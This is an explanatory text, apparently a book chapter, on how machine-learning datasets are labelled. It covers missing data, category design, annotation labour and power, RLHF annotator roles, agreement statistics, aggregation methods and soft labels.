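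Another common option is to fill each gap with the median, the middle recorded income. All 1,000 people stay in the table, and the default rate remains 12%. But suppose the median is $40,000, 100 of the 800 people with recorded incomes earn about that much, and income makes no difference to repayment. Ten of these 100 defaulted. Filling in the median adds 200 people and 40 defaults to their group, which now has 50 defaults among 300 people, or 16.7%. A model trained on this table will learn that people with middling incomes are riskier than both the poor and the rich, although the recorded incomes show no such difference.

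The bank could also treat "missing" as its own category, alongside the income bands. The model can then estimate 10% for people with a recorded income and 20% for people without one.

| Treatment of missing incomes | Default rate in the data | Estimate for incomes near $40,000 | Estimate for other recorded incomes | Estimate for missing incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the records | 10% | 10% | 10% | None |
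| Fill in the median | 12% | 16.7% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Treat "missing" as a category | 12% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

If the bank refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 15%, filling in missing incomes with the median leads it to refuse the 100 middle earners, though they are no riskier than anyone else with a recorded income. Treating "missing" as a category avoids this and gives the most accurate estimates. But it raises an applicant's estimated risk because they left the income box empty, and the bank has to decide whether to accept that.

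The answer may depend on why the boxes are empty. Perhaps 100 of the 200 people declined to state their income, and 30 of them defaulted. A branch lost the forms of the other 100 people, 10 of whom defaulted. A single "missing" category gives everyone a risk of 20%, although the rate was 30% among those who declined and 10% among the others. Nobody can tell the two groups apart from the table alone, because their empty cells look the same.

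The same problem occurs in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), a dataset that many students and researchers have used for practice. One column records the shape of the root as a letter, such as "b" for bulbous or "c" for club, and uses a question mark for missing values. A program will treat the question mark as another type of root unless somebody specifies that it means a missing value.

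### The categories

Annotators need defined categories before they can label the cleaned observations, and how well they understand the definitions depends on the instructions. The main decision is how finely to divide things that may have no natural boundaries. In *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020) trained a model to map the ground where the Rosalind Franklin rover is meant to land on Mars. They labelled about 1,500 small squares of satellite imagery by hand, using classes for different kinds of bedrock, loose ground, ripples and boulders. The model scored 74% with all 14 classes and 92% with the classes merged into five groups.

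Högberg and colleagues present these figures as the accuracy of two models, the second trained on a new ground truth with five classes. Barrett and colleagues, however, give both figures for the final run of the model, and report them as intersection over union rather than accuracy. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators put in the class by the number that either put in it. The score is the average over all classes.

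Suppose the annotators labelled 100 pixels as textured bedrock and 100 as fractured bedrock, and the model mistook 20 of each for the other. Its accuracy is 80%. For textured bedrock, 80 pixels were both labelled and predicted as textured, and 120 were labelled or predicted as textured, so the intersection over union is 80/120, or 67%. Merging the two classes into "bedrock" raises both figures to 100%, because confusing one kind with the other no longer counts as a mistake. If both of Barrett and colleagues' scores come from one set of predictions, as their description suggests, then the rise from 74% to 92% happened in the same way, without the model learning anything new about Mars.

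The merging was defensible because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, many of the surface classes shade into each other, so no model or geologist could separate them with complete reliability. Most of the confusion was between classes in the same broad group. But some kinds of bedrock are harder for a rover to cross than others, and a planner who has only the five groups can't tell which kind lies ahead. As Högberg and colleagues say, the right set of classes depends on what the map is for.

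The same holds for deciding what counts as a correct answer. Barrett and colleagues also checked a sample of locations on the finished map. The model was right at 53% of these locations when they judged individual pixels, at 72% when they judged the landscape of the area as a whole, and at 88% when they also merged the classes.

The mushroom dataset comes from a field guide by the Audubon Society, a nature conservation organisation, which sorted species into definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and "of unknown edibility and not recommended". Whoever prepared the dataset combined the unknown species with the poisonous ones, so the label "poisonous" means something like "don't eat this". This is sensible for someone picking dinner, because eating a poisonous mushroom can be fatal, while rejecting an edible one only means missing a meal.

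A scientist studying which features go with poison needs "poisonous" to mean what it normally means. Suppose a guide lists ten species with pale caps, of which five are edible, two are poisonous and three are unknown. Combining the unknown species with the poisonous ones makes half of the pale species "poisonous". Leaving them out makes the share two in seven, or 29%. Keeping three classes would have let each user decide how to treat the unknown species. Users can no longer undo the merging, because the dataset's columns describe caps, gills and stalks but don't name the species, so nobody can simply look up a row in the guide.

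The repository's page states that the classes were merged, and people still use the merged data. *Classification and selection of the main features for the identification of toxicity* (2024) trained models on the merged labels and said that the dataset's age does not affect the results, because the features it records do not change with time. That is reasonable for a feature like cap shape, but "unknown edibility" describes what the guide's writers knew at the time, and somebody may have found out more since.

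Researchers who study other people's categories also have to choose their own. To compare Black and White patients, Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, including those who also identified with another race. Of the remaining patients, they excluded those who identified with other races, such as Hispanic patients, and counted the rest as White. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying people with more than one racial identity. A different rule would have moved some patients between the groups, but the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions is probably too large for a few reassigned patients to explain.

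### Finding data and creating it

Muller and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 data science professionals and ordered five ways of working with data by how much people intervene in it: discovery (finding existing data), capture, curation, design and creation (making new data). Photographing craters is a form of capture, cleaning is a form of curation, and choosing targets and categories comes closest to design.

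Discovery can come before the choice of target and influence it. Insurers have to record what they pay for every patient, so a developer looking for something to predict finds a complete column of costs. A column for health needs would take far more work, since the developer would have to decide what to include and assemble it from diagnoses and laboratory results. Obermeyer and colleagues warn against "convenient, seemingly effective proxies", and cost was convenient largely because insurers had already recorded it.

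Creation includes labels, both the ones annotators write and the single label a team makes by combining several. People also create examples. The 8,124 mushrooms in the UCI dataset are "hypothetical samples" of 23 species, an average of about 353 per species. If a team splits them at random into training and test sets, every species will almost certainly appear in both. A high score then shows that the model has recovered the descriptions in a field guide, but it is little evidence of how well the model would classify a real mushroom that has been damaged.

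Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021), in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks*, built a larger replacement with 173 species from a textbook. They could have chosen new categories but again used two, edible and poisonous, and they gave their simulated mushrooms the same structure as the 1987 data. This makes the two datasets easy to compare, but it also means that a decision from the 1980s still shapes the new one.

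Researchers can be certain of a label when they create the example themselves. Högberg and colleagues mention researchers who inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to test how well people and models could find them. These researchers knew exactly where each nodule was without relying on a radiologist's opinion, but they had to decide what a nodule looks like. If the artificial nodules had sharper edges than real tumours, a model could find every one and still miss cancers in patients.

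### Learning without labels

A team might hope to avoid these decisions by using an unsupervised method, which needs no labels. The clustering of dots in the graduate course was one example. Bechmann and Bowker used another, a topic model, to find out what kinds of content people see in their Facebook news feeds. A topic model treats each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The program works out both from which words tend to occur together.

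The researchers still had to tell the program how many topics to find. They also had to decide which words carried meaning when they cleaned the text, and afterwards they read the groups of words and named them. Bechmann and Bowker list further choices that can exclude people, such as translating everything into one language or removing users who post unusually little or unusually much. Before any of this, a study of Facebook leaves out everyone who doesn't use it.

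Bechmann and Bowker conclude that a seemingly unsupervised model "becomes extremely supervised", which slightly overstates the case. A model trained on labels can only reproduce categories the team fixed in advance, while a topic model can group words in ways nobody on the team expected, even if the team chose the number of topics. Bechmann and Bowker offer their experiments as illustrations and don't measure how much each choice changed the topics. But they do show that choices about cleaning and categories remain without labels, and that some of them move to the end of the process.

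Suppose a team uses a program to sort posts about elections, football and recipes into two topics. The program may well group elections with football, because both involve winning, losing and choosing sides. Somebody then reads that topic's most probable words, "win", "lose", "party" and "team", and has to name it. If they name it "politics", a campaign that pays to reach people interested in politics will also reach many football fans.

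## Who decides what a label means?

A team that names a topic "politics" can read the posts, choose the name and use the results itself. In commercial labelling, these jobs are often split among people in different countries. One company decides what it wants labelled, a manager at another explains the task, and annotators who may never have heard of the product carry it out.

Miceli and colleagues, who quote Gillespie's phrase "mechanical neutrality", studied who in this chain decides what an image shows. In June and July 2019 they did fieldwork at two annotation companies. The company in Buenos Aires employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them $1.70 an hour, Argentina's legal minimum at the time. The company in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, mostly refugees from the Middle East, whom it paid by the picture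 or sometimes by the annotation. For their 24 interviews, the researchers also spoke to managers of larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and to staff of a Berlin computer vision company that orders labels.

### Scratches, vehicles and faces

A Spanish client sent the Sofia company photographs of damaged cars. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. The client supplied step-by-step instructions and software built for the task. Eva, the company's founder, believed the labels would train an app for reporting damage to insurers or car rental firms. Ali, who briefed the annotators and reviewed their work, didn't know what the labels were for and said he didn't ask.

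Two careful people can disagree about where a scratch ends or how bad a dent is. When the annotators' labels visibly differed, Ali called them into the office and worked with them for a few hours. Eva considered these "alignment meetings" important and said their aim was "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

The meetings make the labels more consistent, but they also change what that consistency is evidence of. Suppose two annotators call a dent "minor", a third calls it "severe", and Ali tells them that such dents are minor. If all three then label the next hundred such dents "minor", the dataset will contain a hundred unanimous labels that rest on one decision by Ali.

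A large local corporation asked the Buenos Aires company to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, but didn't specify the categories. The corporation gave the same job to several annotation companies and planned to sign a contract with the best. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst worked together on the first hour of video. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and soon added pickups, SUVs and semi-trucks. Then they wondered whether SUVs counted as cars, and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

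The team tried "to guess what the client would value the most", as the quality analyst, Nati, put it, when they could have chosen whatever categories seemed sensible to them. The reviewer, Elisabeth, said they weren't used to such ambiguity. In an earlier project, she had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she "had been wrong all along".

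Elisabeth may have been wrong only about what the client wanted. The best way to group vehicles depends on what the count is for, and a team that doesn't know its purpose can only guess.

In the third project, a Bulgarian computer vision company sent the Sofia annotators pictures like those on anyone's phone, including selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. The labels were meant for a facial recognition model. In a short email, the client told annotators to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age and ethnicity. Sex was male or female. The ethnicities were "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". The age classes were:

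| Class | Age in years |
|---|---|
| Baby | 0–2 |
| Boy or girl | 2–16 |
| Man or woman | 16–65 |
| Old man or old woman | 65 and over |

The age bands overlap at their edges. If the client meant whole years, a two-year-old is both a baby and a boy or girl, and people aged 16 and 65 also belong in two classes. This probably spoiled few labels, because nobody can reliably tell a 65-year-old from a 66-year-old in a selfie. The ethnicity list is a more serious problem because it mixes nationalities with much broader groups and has no obvious place for Kenyans. People from the Middle East, including most of the company's annotators, have no obvious place either, unless the client meant "Caucasian" to cover them.

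The annotators called the task easy. Ali said that nobody had asked him any questions about it. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell by looking whether a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around someone's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" In the same conversation, he remembered the class "woman" as starting at 15, although the client had written 16.

Ali gave this interview in fairly basic English, and Miceli and colleagues report that some interviewees in Sofia simplified their answers because of the language. He may have used "easy" to mean that the instructions were short, rather than that anyone can see ethnicity in a face. But the absence of questions doesn't depend on his English, and it suggests that the annotators assigned ethnicities to strangers without asking the client what the classes meant.

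Some people at the company did see a problem. Eva called the project one of the most "controversial" they had, but she didn't expect clients to spend time or money on such concerns. Anna, an intern assessing the company's social impact, suspected that clients would prefer an outsourcing company "that doesn't ask too many questions".

### Quality as what the client expects

Miceli and colleagues base their argument on how the companies handled annotators' doubts. In Buenos Aires, an annotator with a question went to a reviewer, who could pass it to the team leader, then the quality analysts, and finally the client. Some clients add further layers by hiring outside consultants or by giving the same images to competing companies and comparing the results. At both companies, annotators took questions to their superiors more often than they settled them among themselves.

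Adding layers of review doesn't necessarily make labels more trustworthy, because reviewers don't judge each image afresh. When Miceli and colleagues asked what quality meant, people at both companies, and the managers they interviewed elsewhere, said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects. A reviewer who applies this standard can catch an annotator who misuses the client's classes, but can't object to the classes themselves. In the faces project, a reviewer could change "Korean" to "Japanese" but had no way to record that the person was Syrian.

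To explain why annotators accept this, Miceli and colleagues use the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, "the authority to impose meanings that will appear as legitimate". Such power depends on people accepting that somebody is entitled to define the classes, and no longer noticing that somebody did. Eva expressed this acceptance when she said that her company usually obeys clients because their interpretation is usually the one that makes sense. Ali seems to have stopped noticing that somebody had defined the classes, since he treated them as something one could see by zooming in. Miceli and colleagues call the classes "arbitrary" because clients had discretion and used it in their own interest, not because they chose at random.

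If Eva had replaced every annotator on the faces project, the new ones would have received the same email with the same seven ethnicities. Much of the earlier research on biased labels, however, treated the annotators' own opinions and prejudices as the main cause, which implied that a requester with a biased dataset should train the annotators better or hire different ones.

But deferring to the client is often reasonable. If an insurer wants to send an inspector to every car with "severe" damage, the insurer should define "severe", and annotators who insisted on their own definition would make the app worse. Miceli and colleagues deny that standardisation is harmful in itself, and they found that annotators welcomed clear instructions. The argument is stronger for classifying faces than for grading car damage, because a phone company's supplier can decide which classes its product needs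 but knows no more than anyone else about whether a stranger in a photograph is Latino.

The theory is also hard to test with interviews. If the annotators had complained about the classes, that would have been evidence that the client imposed them. Miceli and colleagues take their silence as evidence that the classes had come to seem natural, but the annotators might also have thought the list absurd and kept quiet because they needed the work. Elisabeth's story is better evidence, because she held a firm opinion, gave it up when the client disagreed, and described this as discovering a mistake rather than losing an argument.

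We can't tell from two companies how common any of this is. Miceli and colleagues chose companies with traditional management partly because they expected hierarchies to be easier to trace there. They also looked for companies that employ vulnerable people, partly because they expected tensions over power to be more prominent. In Sofia, the founder proposed the interviewees. The managers and practitioners they consulted elsewhere said that layered review is normal in the industry, but there were only a handful of them.

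Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three online labour platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, 41 with data workers. Here too, they found that requesters used instructions to impose their own ways of classifying things. In one example from the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, also titled *The data-production dispositif*, requesters asked workers to sort faces into "female" and "male". According to the summary, two classes are easier to compute with than a more complex scheme.

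Miceli and Posada put more weight on money when they explain why workers comply. Workers in poor areas who depend on these tasks have little choice but to follow the instructions, whatever they think of them. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the idea that the classes seem natural to workers. It also implies that workers might object once they could do so without risking their income, whereas workers who find the classes natural wouldn't object even if their jobs were secure.

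### What annotators add

Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, seem at first to contradict this account. They interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collect and annotate images of people according to concepts such as demographic group and clothing. Clients often expected these workers to be as quick and objective as a computer. But the workers' positionality (how their place in society affects the way they see things) influenced which images they collected and how they labelled them. When clients' instructions ignored this influence, the data could contain unintended social biases.

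The two accounts are compatible because choosing the classes and choosing among them are different decisions. The email to Sofia settled that there would be seven ethnicities, but not which one a particular face would get. The client also wanted five freely chosen keywords for each picture. The annotator who supplied them found most of them "pretty obvious", but an annotator with another background might have found different words obvious. If a client asks for pictures of "formal clothes", a worker in Lagos may send photographs of embroidered robes while a worker in Berlin sends photographs of dark suits, and both will have followed instructions.

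Scheuerman and colleagues describe clients' expectations, like annotators' judgements, as products of particular social positions, and they do not treat annotators as the main problem. They also criticise attempts to remove bias that assume doing so would reveal a correct, position-free label.

Researchers disagree about how much room annotators have for interpretation. Miceli and colleagues think that hierarchy suppresses annotators' interpretations in most cases, while Scheuerman and colleagues stress how much of those interpretations survives. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the annotators and the instructions separately. Suppose annotators in Sofia and Buenos Aires label the same 1,000 faces with the client's seven ethnicities, and the two groups disagree on 80. Both groups then repeat the task with "Middle Eastern" as an eighth class, and each changes 150 labels. The client's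 list would then matter more than the choice of city. Neither study made this comparison, and the answer would surely vary with the task, because annotators have more room when they judge someone's ethnicity than when they decide whether a dent is in the door or the hood.

Requesters also choose the annotators. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) observes that they often select crowdworkers by measures of quality rather than by knowledge or lived experience. The requester may then not know whose judgement the labels reflect, even for subjective material such as hate speech. The requesters in *The Problems with Proxies* relied on improvised qualification tasks that failed to respect workers' expertise. Annotators' backgrounds can therefore affect the labels even when annotators have no authority over them.

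### Twenty-five an hour

A client can also influence labels without giving an opinion on any of them. For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues spent 160 hours in the summer of 2022 at two annotation centres in India, where managers counted nearly everything. One team leader reminded annotators each hour to update their totals and told them they could leave for lunch only if they had done 25 tasks an hour.

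The centres tried out each new kind of task to find a realistic target, but the client had to approve it. On a mapping project, the team found that it could manage 50 tasks an hour, while the client expected 60 to 70. Going from 50 to 70 cuts the time for each task from 72 seconds to about 51, which leaves annotators less time to think about a doubtful case or ask a colleague. A senior manager complained that clients also ignored fatigue, since annotators can't keep up the pace of a one-hour trial for weeks.

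When a quality checker changed an annotator's verdict, the centre recorded the original verdict as the annotator's error. Managers rated each annotator from 1 to 4 by combining accuracy, productivity and a "goodwill" score, which covered such things as compliance and how often someone asked for time off. The system could not record a disagreement between an annotator and a checker over a case with no clear answer.

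Annotators responded sensibly to these incentives. Teju, who had to decide whether two listings in online shops were for the same product, couldn't tell whether one was for a film or a video game. Several colleagues read the description and weren't sure either. One, Ram, advised her to skip the task, because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture.

Suppose an annotator receives 100 tasks, ten of them as unclear as Teju's. If she gets all the clear ones right and the checker agrees with half of her verdicts on the unclear ones, her accuracy is 95%. If she skips the unclear ones, it is 100%. The client receives labels that look better, but the hardest examples are missing, and nobody has told the client that its categories don't fit some of the products.

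The centres also depended on shared judgement that they didn't record. Annotators would tilt their screens towards a neighbour and ask whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back. Some of them checked bills for shops without tills, where cameras and sensors work out what each customer has taken. In one video, an adult came in with three children, who raced around grabbing things while the adult put some of them back. Three or four annotators divided up the family, followed one child each and then agreed on the bill, but the centre's system credited every verdict to one person.

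Both centres worked with the same company, which hoped to learn about its own best practices from the research. Its targets may well be tighter or looser than those elsewhere. But any company that penalises errors and lets workers skip tasks could create the same incentive to skip unclear ones.

Treating every corrected verdict as the annotator's error also hides the cause of a bad label. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish five causes, which the faces project can illustrate:

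| Cause | Meaning | An example from the faces project |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Labelling a toddler "old man" |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | A girl known to be exactly two years old |
| Impossibility | The data does not contain the answer | Telling 64 from 66 in a selfie |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the annotator's values or assumptions | Choosing an ethnicity by appearance |
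| Identity | The wrong person, or a machine, is doing the labelling | Using a program when the client wanted people's impressions |

Retraining annotators helps only with errors such as the mislabelled toddler. The client could have removed the ambiguity by rewriting one line of its email, but no instruction would let annotators determine a person's exact age from a photograph. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which managers often treated labels with low agreement as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. These annotators lost money over tasks that may have been unclear or impossible.

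### When the annotators know best

The balance of power changes when the people who define the labels also apply them. In late 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had all annotated data, nine of whom had also managed annotation. One was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, such as remarks that sexualised a woman. Her team chose to label each longer exchange as one unit, because interruptions made single sentences hard to label and the team expected larger units to improve agreement between annotators.

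If a lawyer makes the same sexual claim about a woman five times in one exchange, the team counts it once, the same as a passing remark. The researcher knew that this discards the repetition, which may matter because jurors who hear a claim five times may be more affected by it than those who hear it once. She described the decision as a question of what to prioritise, whereas Ali thought everything was clear.

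Even so, these researchers could not define quality entirely for themselves. Most measured agreement between annotators and tried to raise it, although several acknowledged that annotators can agree and still be wrong. They felt they needed high agreement before outsiders would accept their labels as valid. One spoke of a gap between what a reviewer considers good enough and what researchers ought to be doing. Peer reviewers had some of the influence that clients had in Sofia, though researchers can argue with reviewers more easily than a refugee paid by the picture can argue with a client.

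In medicine, expertise gives annotators an authority that those in Sofia lacked. *Whose Ground Truth?* mentions medical images as a case where professional knowledge matters, and a company that pays a radiologist to mark tumours can hardly claim to know better than she does what a tumour looks like. But the company still decides which labels she can choose from and what she should do when she is unsure. Suppose she sees a small shadow that she would normally scan again in six months. If the form allows only "tumour" and "no tumour", she has to give an answer that she would never give a patient. A company that wants to catch every possible cancer may tell her to choose "tumour" when in doubt, while one that wants to avoid needless biopsies may tell her to choose "no tumour".

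Seven of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that limits such as time and money kept them from using experts regularly. All ten were in North America and half worked on legal material, so the figure doesn't show how often companies face the same problem.

### Helpful, harmless and according to whom

Companies that build language models ask annotators to judge qualities even less definite than severity or ethnicity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare a model's answers to the same prompt and choose, for example, the more helpful or less harmful one. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce such answers. How annotators interpret "harmful" can therefore affect the answers that millions of people receive.

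Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives three possible reasons why a developer should care what annotators think. Suppose an annotator judges a joke harmful and the developer's own researchers don't. If her job is to apply the researchers' judgement to cases they have no time for, she has made a mistake and they can overrule her. If her job is to provide evidence about harm, they should consider whether she has noticed something they missed. If she belongs to a representative group of the public to which the developer has given authority over such decisions, her judgement counts even if the researchers remain unconvinced.

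OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" when they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. They answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This closely resembles the arrangement in Sofia, except that OpenAI stated whose preferences the labels were meant to reflect.

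Anthropic took a different approach that year, letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and not selecting them by agreement. Coyne classifies this as seeking evidence. Because this gave annotators much of the control over what the words meant, Anthropic's choice of annotators mattered more. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies develop language models, the annotators all lived in the United States, 68% were White, and over 70% had a university education.

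Coyne worries mainly about developers who confuse these roles. A company might tell the public that a broad group decided what its model should refuse, while removing annotators who disagreed with its staff. The annotators would then seem partly responsible for a bad answer, although the company had kept control. Coyne also argues that being hired does not by itself give a single annotator authority. For annotators to have authority, the group would have to represent the public, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by its decisions. By this standard, none of the annotators in Sofia or Buenos Aires had any authority over their labels.

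These examples from 2022 come from the companies' own papers and are weak evidence of current practice. *Decoding Alignment* quotes a later statement by Anthropic that outside data work platforms engage and manage its data workers. At least one organisation is therefore between the developer and the annotators, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the statement who settles disputes over what counts as harmful.

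*PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes how the project screened its annotators. Candidates rated answers for qualities such as factual correctness, safety and fairness, and only those who agreed closely enough with expert labels could continue. This is a good way to exclude people who guess or don't read, but when the quality is fairness, it may also exclude people who read carefully and disagree. Suppose candidates split 60 to 40 over how bluntly a model may criticise the Church, and this affects enough test questions to decide who passes. If the project keeps only the majority, its labels on this subject will be nearly unanimous and won't show that the candidates disagreed.

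The PLLuM developers reserved controversial and toxic prompts for annotators affiliated with NASK, a Polish state research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. This was partly to spare other annotators distressing material, but it also meant that the smallest and most specialised group judged the questions on which Poles are most likely to disagree.

Intermediaries can control what annotators learn even when the annotators are well paid. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compares 7 internal annotators with 40 external ones who worked on systems that look up documents before answering. All were professionals who earned well above the minimum wage. But feedback for the external annotators went in batches to an intermediary at their company, who could choose how to pass it on. Poverty can't explain this arrangement, though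 it may explain why the workers in Venezuela didn't question their instructions.

Some researchers are trying to give annotators more say. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) reports that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners still write most categories and instructions, and describes participatory workshops as an alternative. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues invite crowdworkers to reflect on how their social position affects their labels. A requester can learn a good deal from these reflections that an ordinary label leaves out. An annotator from Damascus might explain, for instance, that none of the seven ethnicities in the email fits her family, but the client would still decide whether to add an eighth.

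## What happens when labellers disagree?

Even if that client had added an eighth ethnicity, two annotators could have put the same face in different classes. Teams expect such differences, so they often have several people label each example. They measure how much those people agree and then combine the labels into one, a step called aggregation.

The percentage of matching labels overstates agreement, because people sometimes match by luck. Suppose Ruth and Sam label the same 100 comments as offensive or inoffensive. They both call 20 offensive and 60 inoffensive, and each calls another ten offensive that the other doesn't. They agree on 80% of the comments. But each of them uses "offensive" 30% of the time, so if they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed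 in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose Ruth and Sam agree that two comments are offensive and 78 are inoffensive, and differ on the other 20. They still agree on 80%, but chance agreement is now 79%, so kappa falls to 0.05. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic with the same values for perfect and chance agreement, also works for more than two annotators.

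Neither statistic shows why people disagree. A team can raise its kappa by rewriting a confusing instruction, by having someone like Ali in Sofia tell annotators what to think, or by dropping annotators who disagree. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pervasive view in the field that high agreement on large amounts of data matters more than the qualitative side of annotation.

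### From several labels to one

The simplest way to aggregate labels is majority vote, which keeps the label that most annotators chose. It handles careless mistakes well. If five annotators each have a 90% chance of labelling a bird correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99% of the time.

Majority vote gives everyone the same weight, even an annotator who is guessing. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights annotators by their estimated reliability. Nobody knows the true labels at the start, so the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' error rates:

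1. For each comment, take the share of annotators who chose "offensive" as a first estimate of the probability that it is offensive.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common offensive comments are. Then estimate how often each annotator uses the label "offensive" for offensive comments, and how often for inoffensive ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each comment.
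4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then give each comment its more probable label.

The third step can overturn a majority. Suppose half of all comments are offensive. Ruth applies the label "offensive" to 95% of offensive comments and 5% of inoffensive ones. For Sam and a third annotator, Tess, the rates are 60% and 40%. Ruth calls a comment offensive and the other two don't. The probability of these three labels is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the comment is offensive, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it isn't. The probability that the comment is offensive is therefore 0.152 / 0.170, or 89%.

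This is an improvement if Sam and Tess are tired. But the method has no source of truth apart from the labels, so Ruth's estimated reliability depends on how well her labels fit everybody else's. Suppose ten annotators label 100 comments. All ten label 40 insults offensive and 40 ordinary remarks inoffensive. The other 20 comments are jokes about disability, which three disabled annotators find offensive and the other seven don't. The first step gives each joke a 30% chance of being offensive. One round of steps 2 and 3 cuts this to about 3 in 100,000. In the final estimates, the seven annotators are perfect, and the three disabled annotators wrongly flag 20 of the 60 comments that the method classes as inoffensive.

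The overlap between the labels suggests that these are not ordinary mistakes. If three people each flagged a third of the 60 inoffensive comments by accident, all three would flag the same comment about once in 27, or roughly twice in total. Here they did so 20 times. The basic Dawid-Skene method cannot use this evidence because it assumes that annotators err independently.

Majority vote and Dawid-Skene share a more basic assumption, that each comment has one true label, which annotators measure with some error, like several thermometers in one room. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy. The assumption works for thermometers because the room has a temperature whatever they read, but how offensive a joke is may depend entirely on how people take it.

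### When three people in ten are offended

Suppose 30% of a website's users find a comment offensive, and a team draws annotators at random from those users. With five annotators, the majority label is "offensive" only if at least three of them come from the 30%. The probability of that is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or about 16%. With fifteen annotators, it is about 5%.

| Annotators | Chance that the majority label is "offensive" | Chance that no annotator is offended |
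|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 17% |
| 15 | 5% | 0.5% |

When a majority vote decides the final label, collecting more labels per comment makes the minority view less likely to appear in the dataset. That is the right result if the 30% who disagree have misread the comment. If they haven't, the team has paid three times as much for a dataset that represents the views of three in ten users less well.

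The team could instead keep all the labels and record the share of annotators who were offended. Going from five annotators to fifteen then cuts the typical error in that share from about 20 percentage points to 12 and almost eliminates the risk of missing the minority altogether.

Researchers call such shares soft labels, and developers can train on them directly. They calculate the usual logarithmic penalty for every class rather than for one correct label, weight each penalty by the class's share, and add the results. Suppose the model gives the comment a 5% chance of being offensive. The penalty is 0.05 if the label is the majority's "inoffensive", but 0.93 if it is "30% offensive, 70% inoffensive". The soft-label penalty is lowest when the model's estimate is exactly 30%, whereas the majority-label penalty keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that the comment is inoffensive.

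Developers can also do this with single labels by drawing a new one at random each time they show the model the comment, so that the label is "offensive" three times in ten. As *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains, the two procedures have the same objective on average. Taking the majority label can be worse than hiring only one annotator per comment. Across many similar comments, a model trained on one random annotator's label for each would learn to estimate about a 30% chance of "offensive", while a model trained on the majority label of fifteen annotators would estimate about 5%.

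### Differences that aren't mistakes

All this matters only if the minority's labels are often reasonable. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that they are, and coins the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to lapses of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views can't both hold. A single ground truth makes more sense for whether a picture contains a bird than for whether a comment is toxic. It is also unclear whether someone who answers "Everything ok?" by saying they are just mad at their agent means yes or no.

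If label variation consisted mostly of slips, collecting many labels should reveal one clear favourite. Researchers tried this in 2020 with ChaosNLI, collecting 100 labels for each of about 3,000 short reasoning problems that had divided earlier annotators. According to *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the variation persisted for most of the problems.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, did something similar for chatbot safety. They had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, while most annotation projects use three to five people per conversation. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The annotators answered 16 questions about topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating from that annotator. After the researchers removed 19 people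 for poor work, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", 6% were "unsure" and the rest were "safe".

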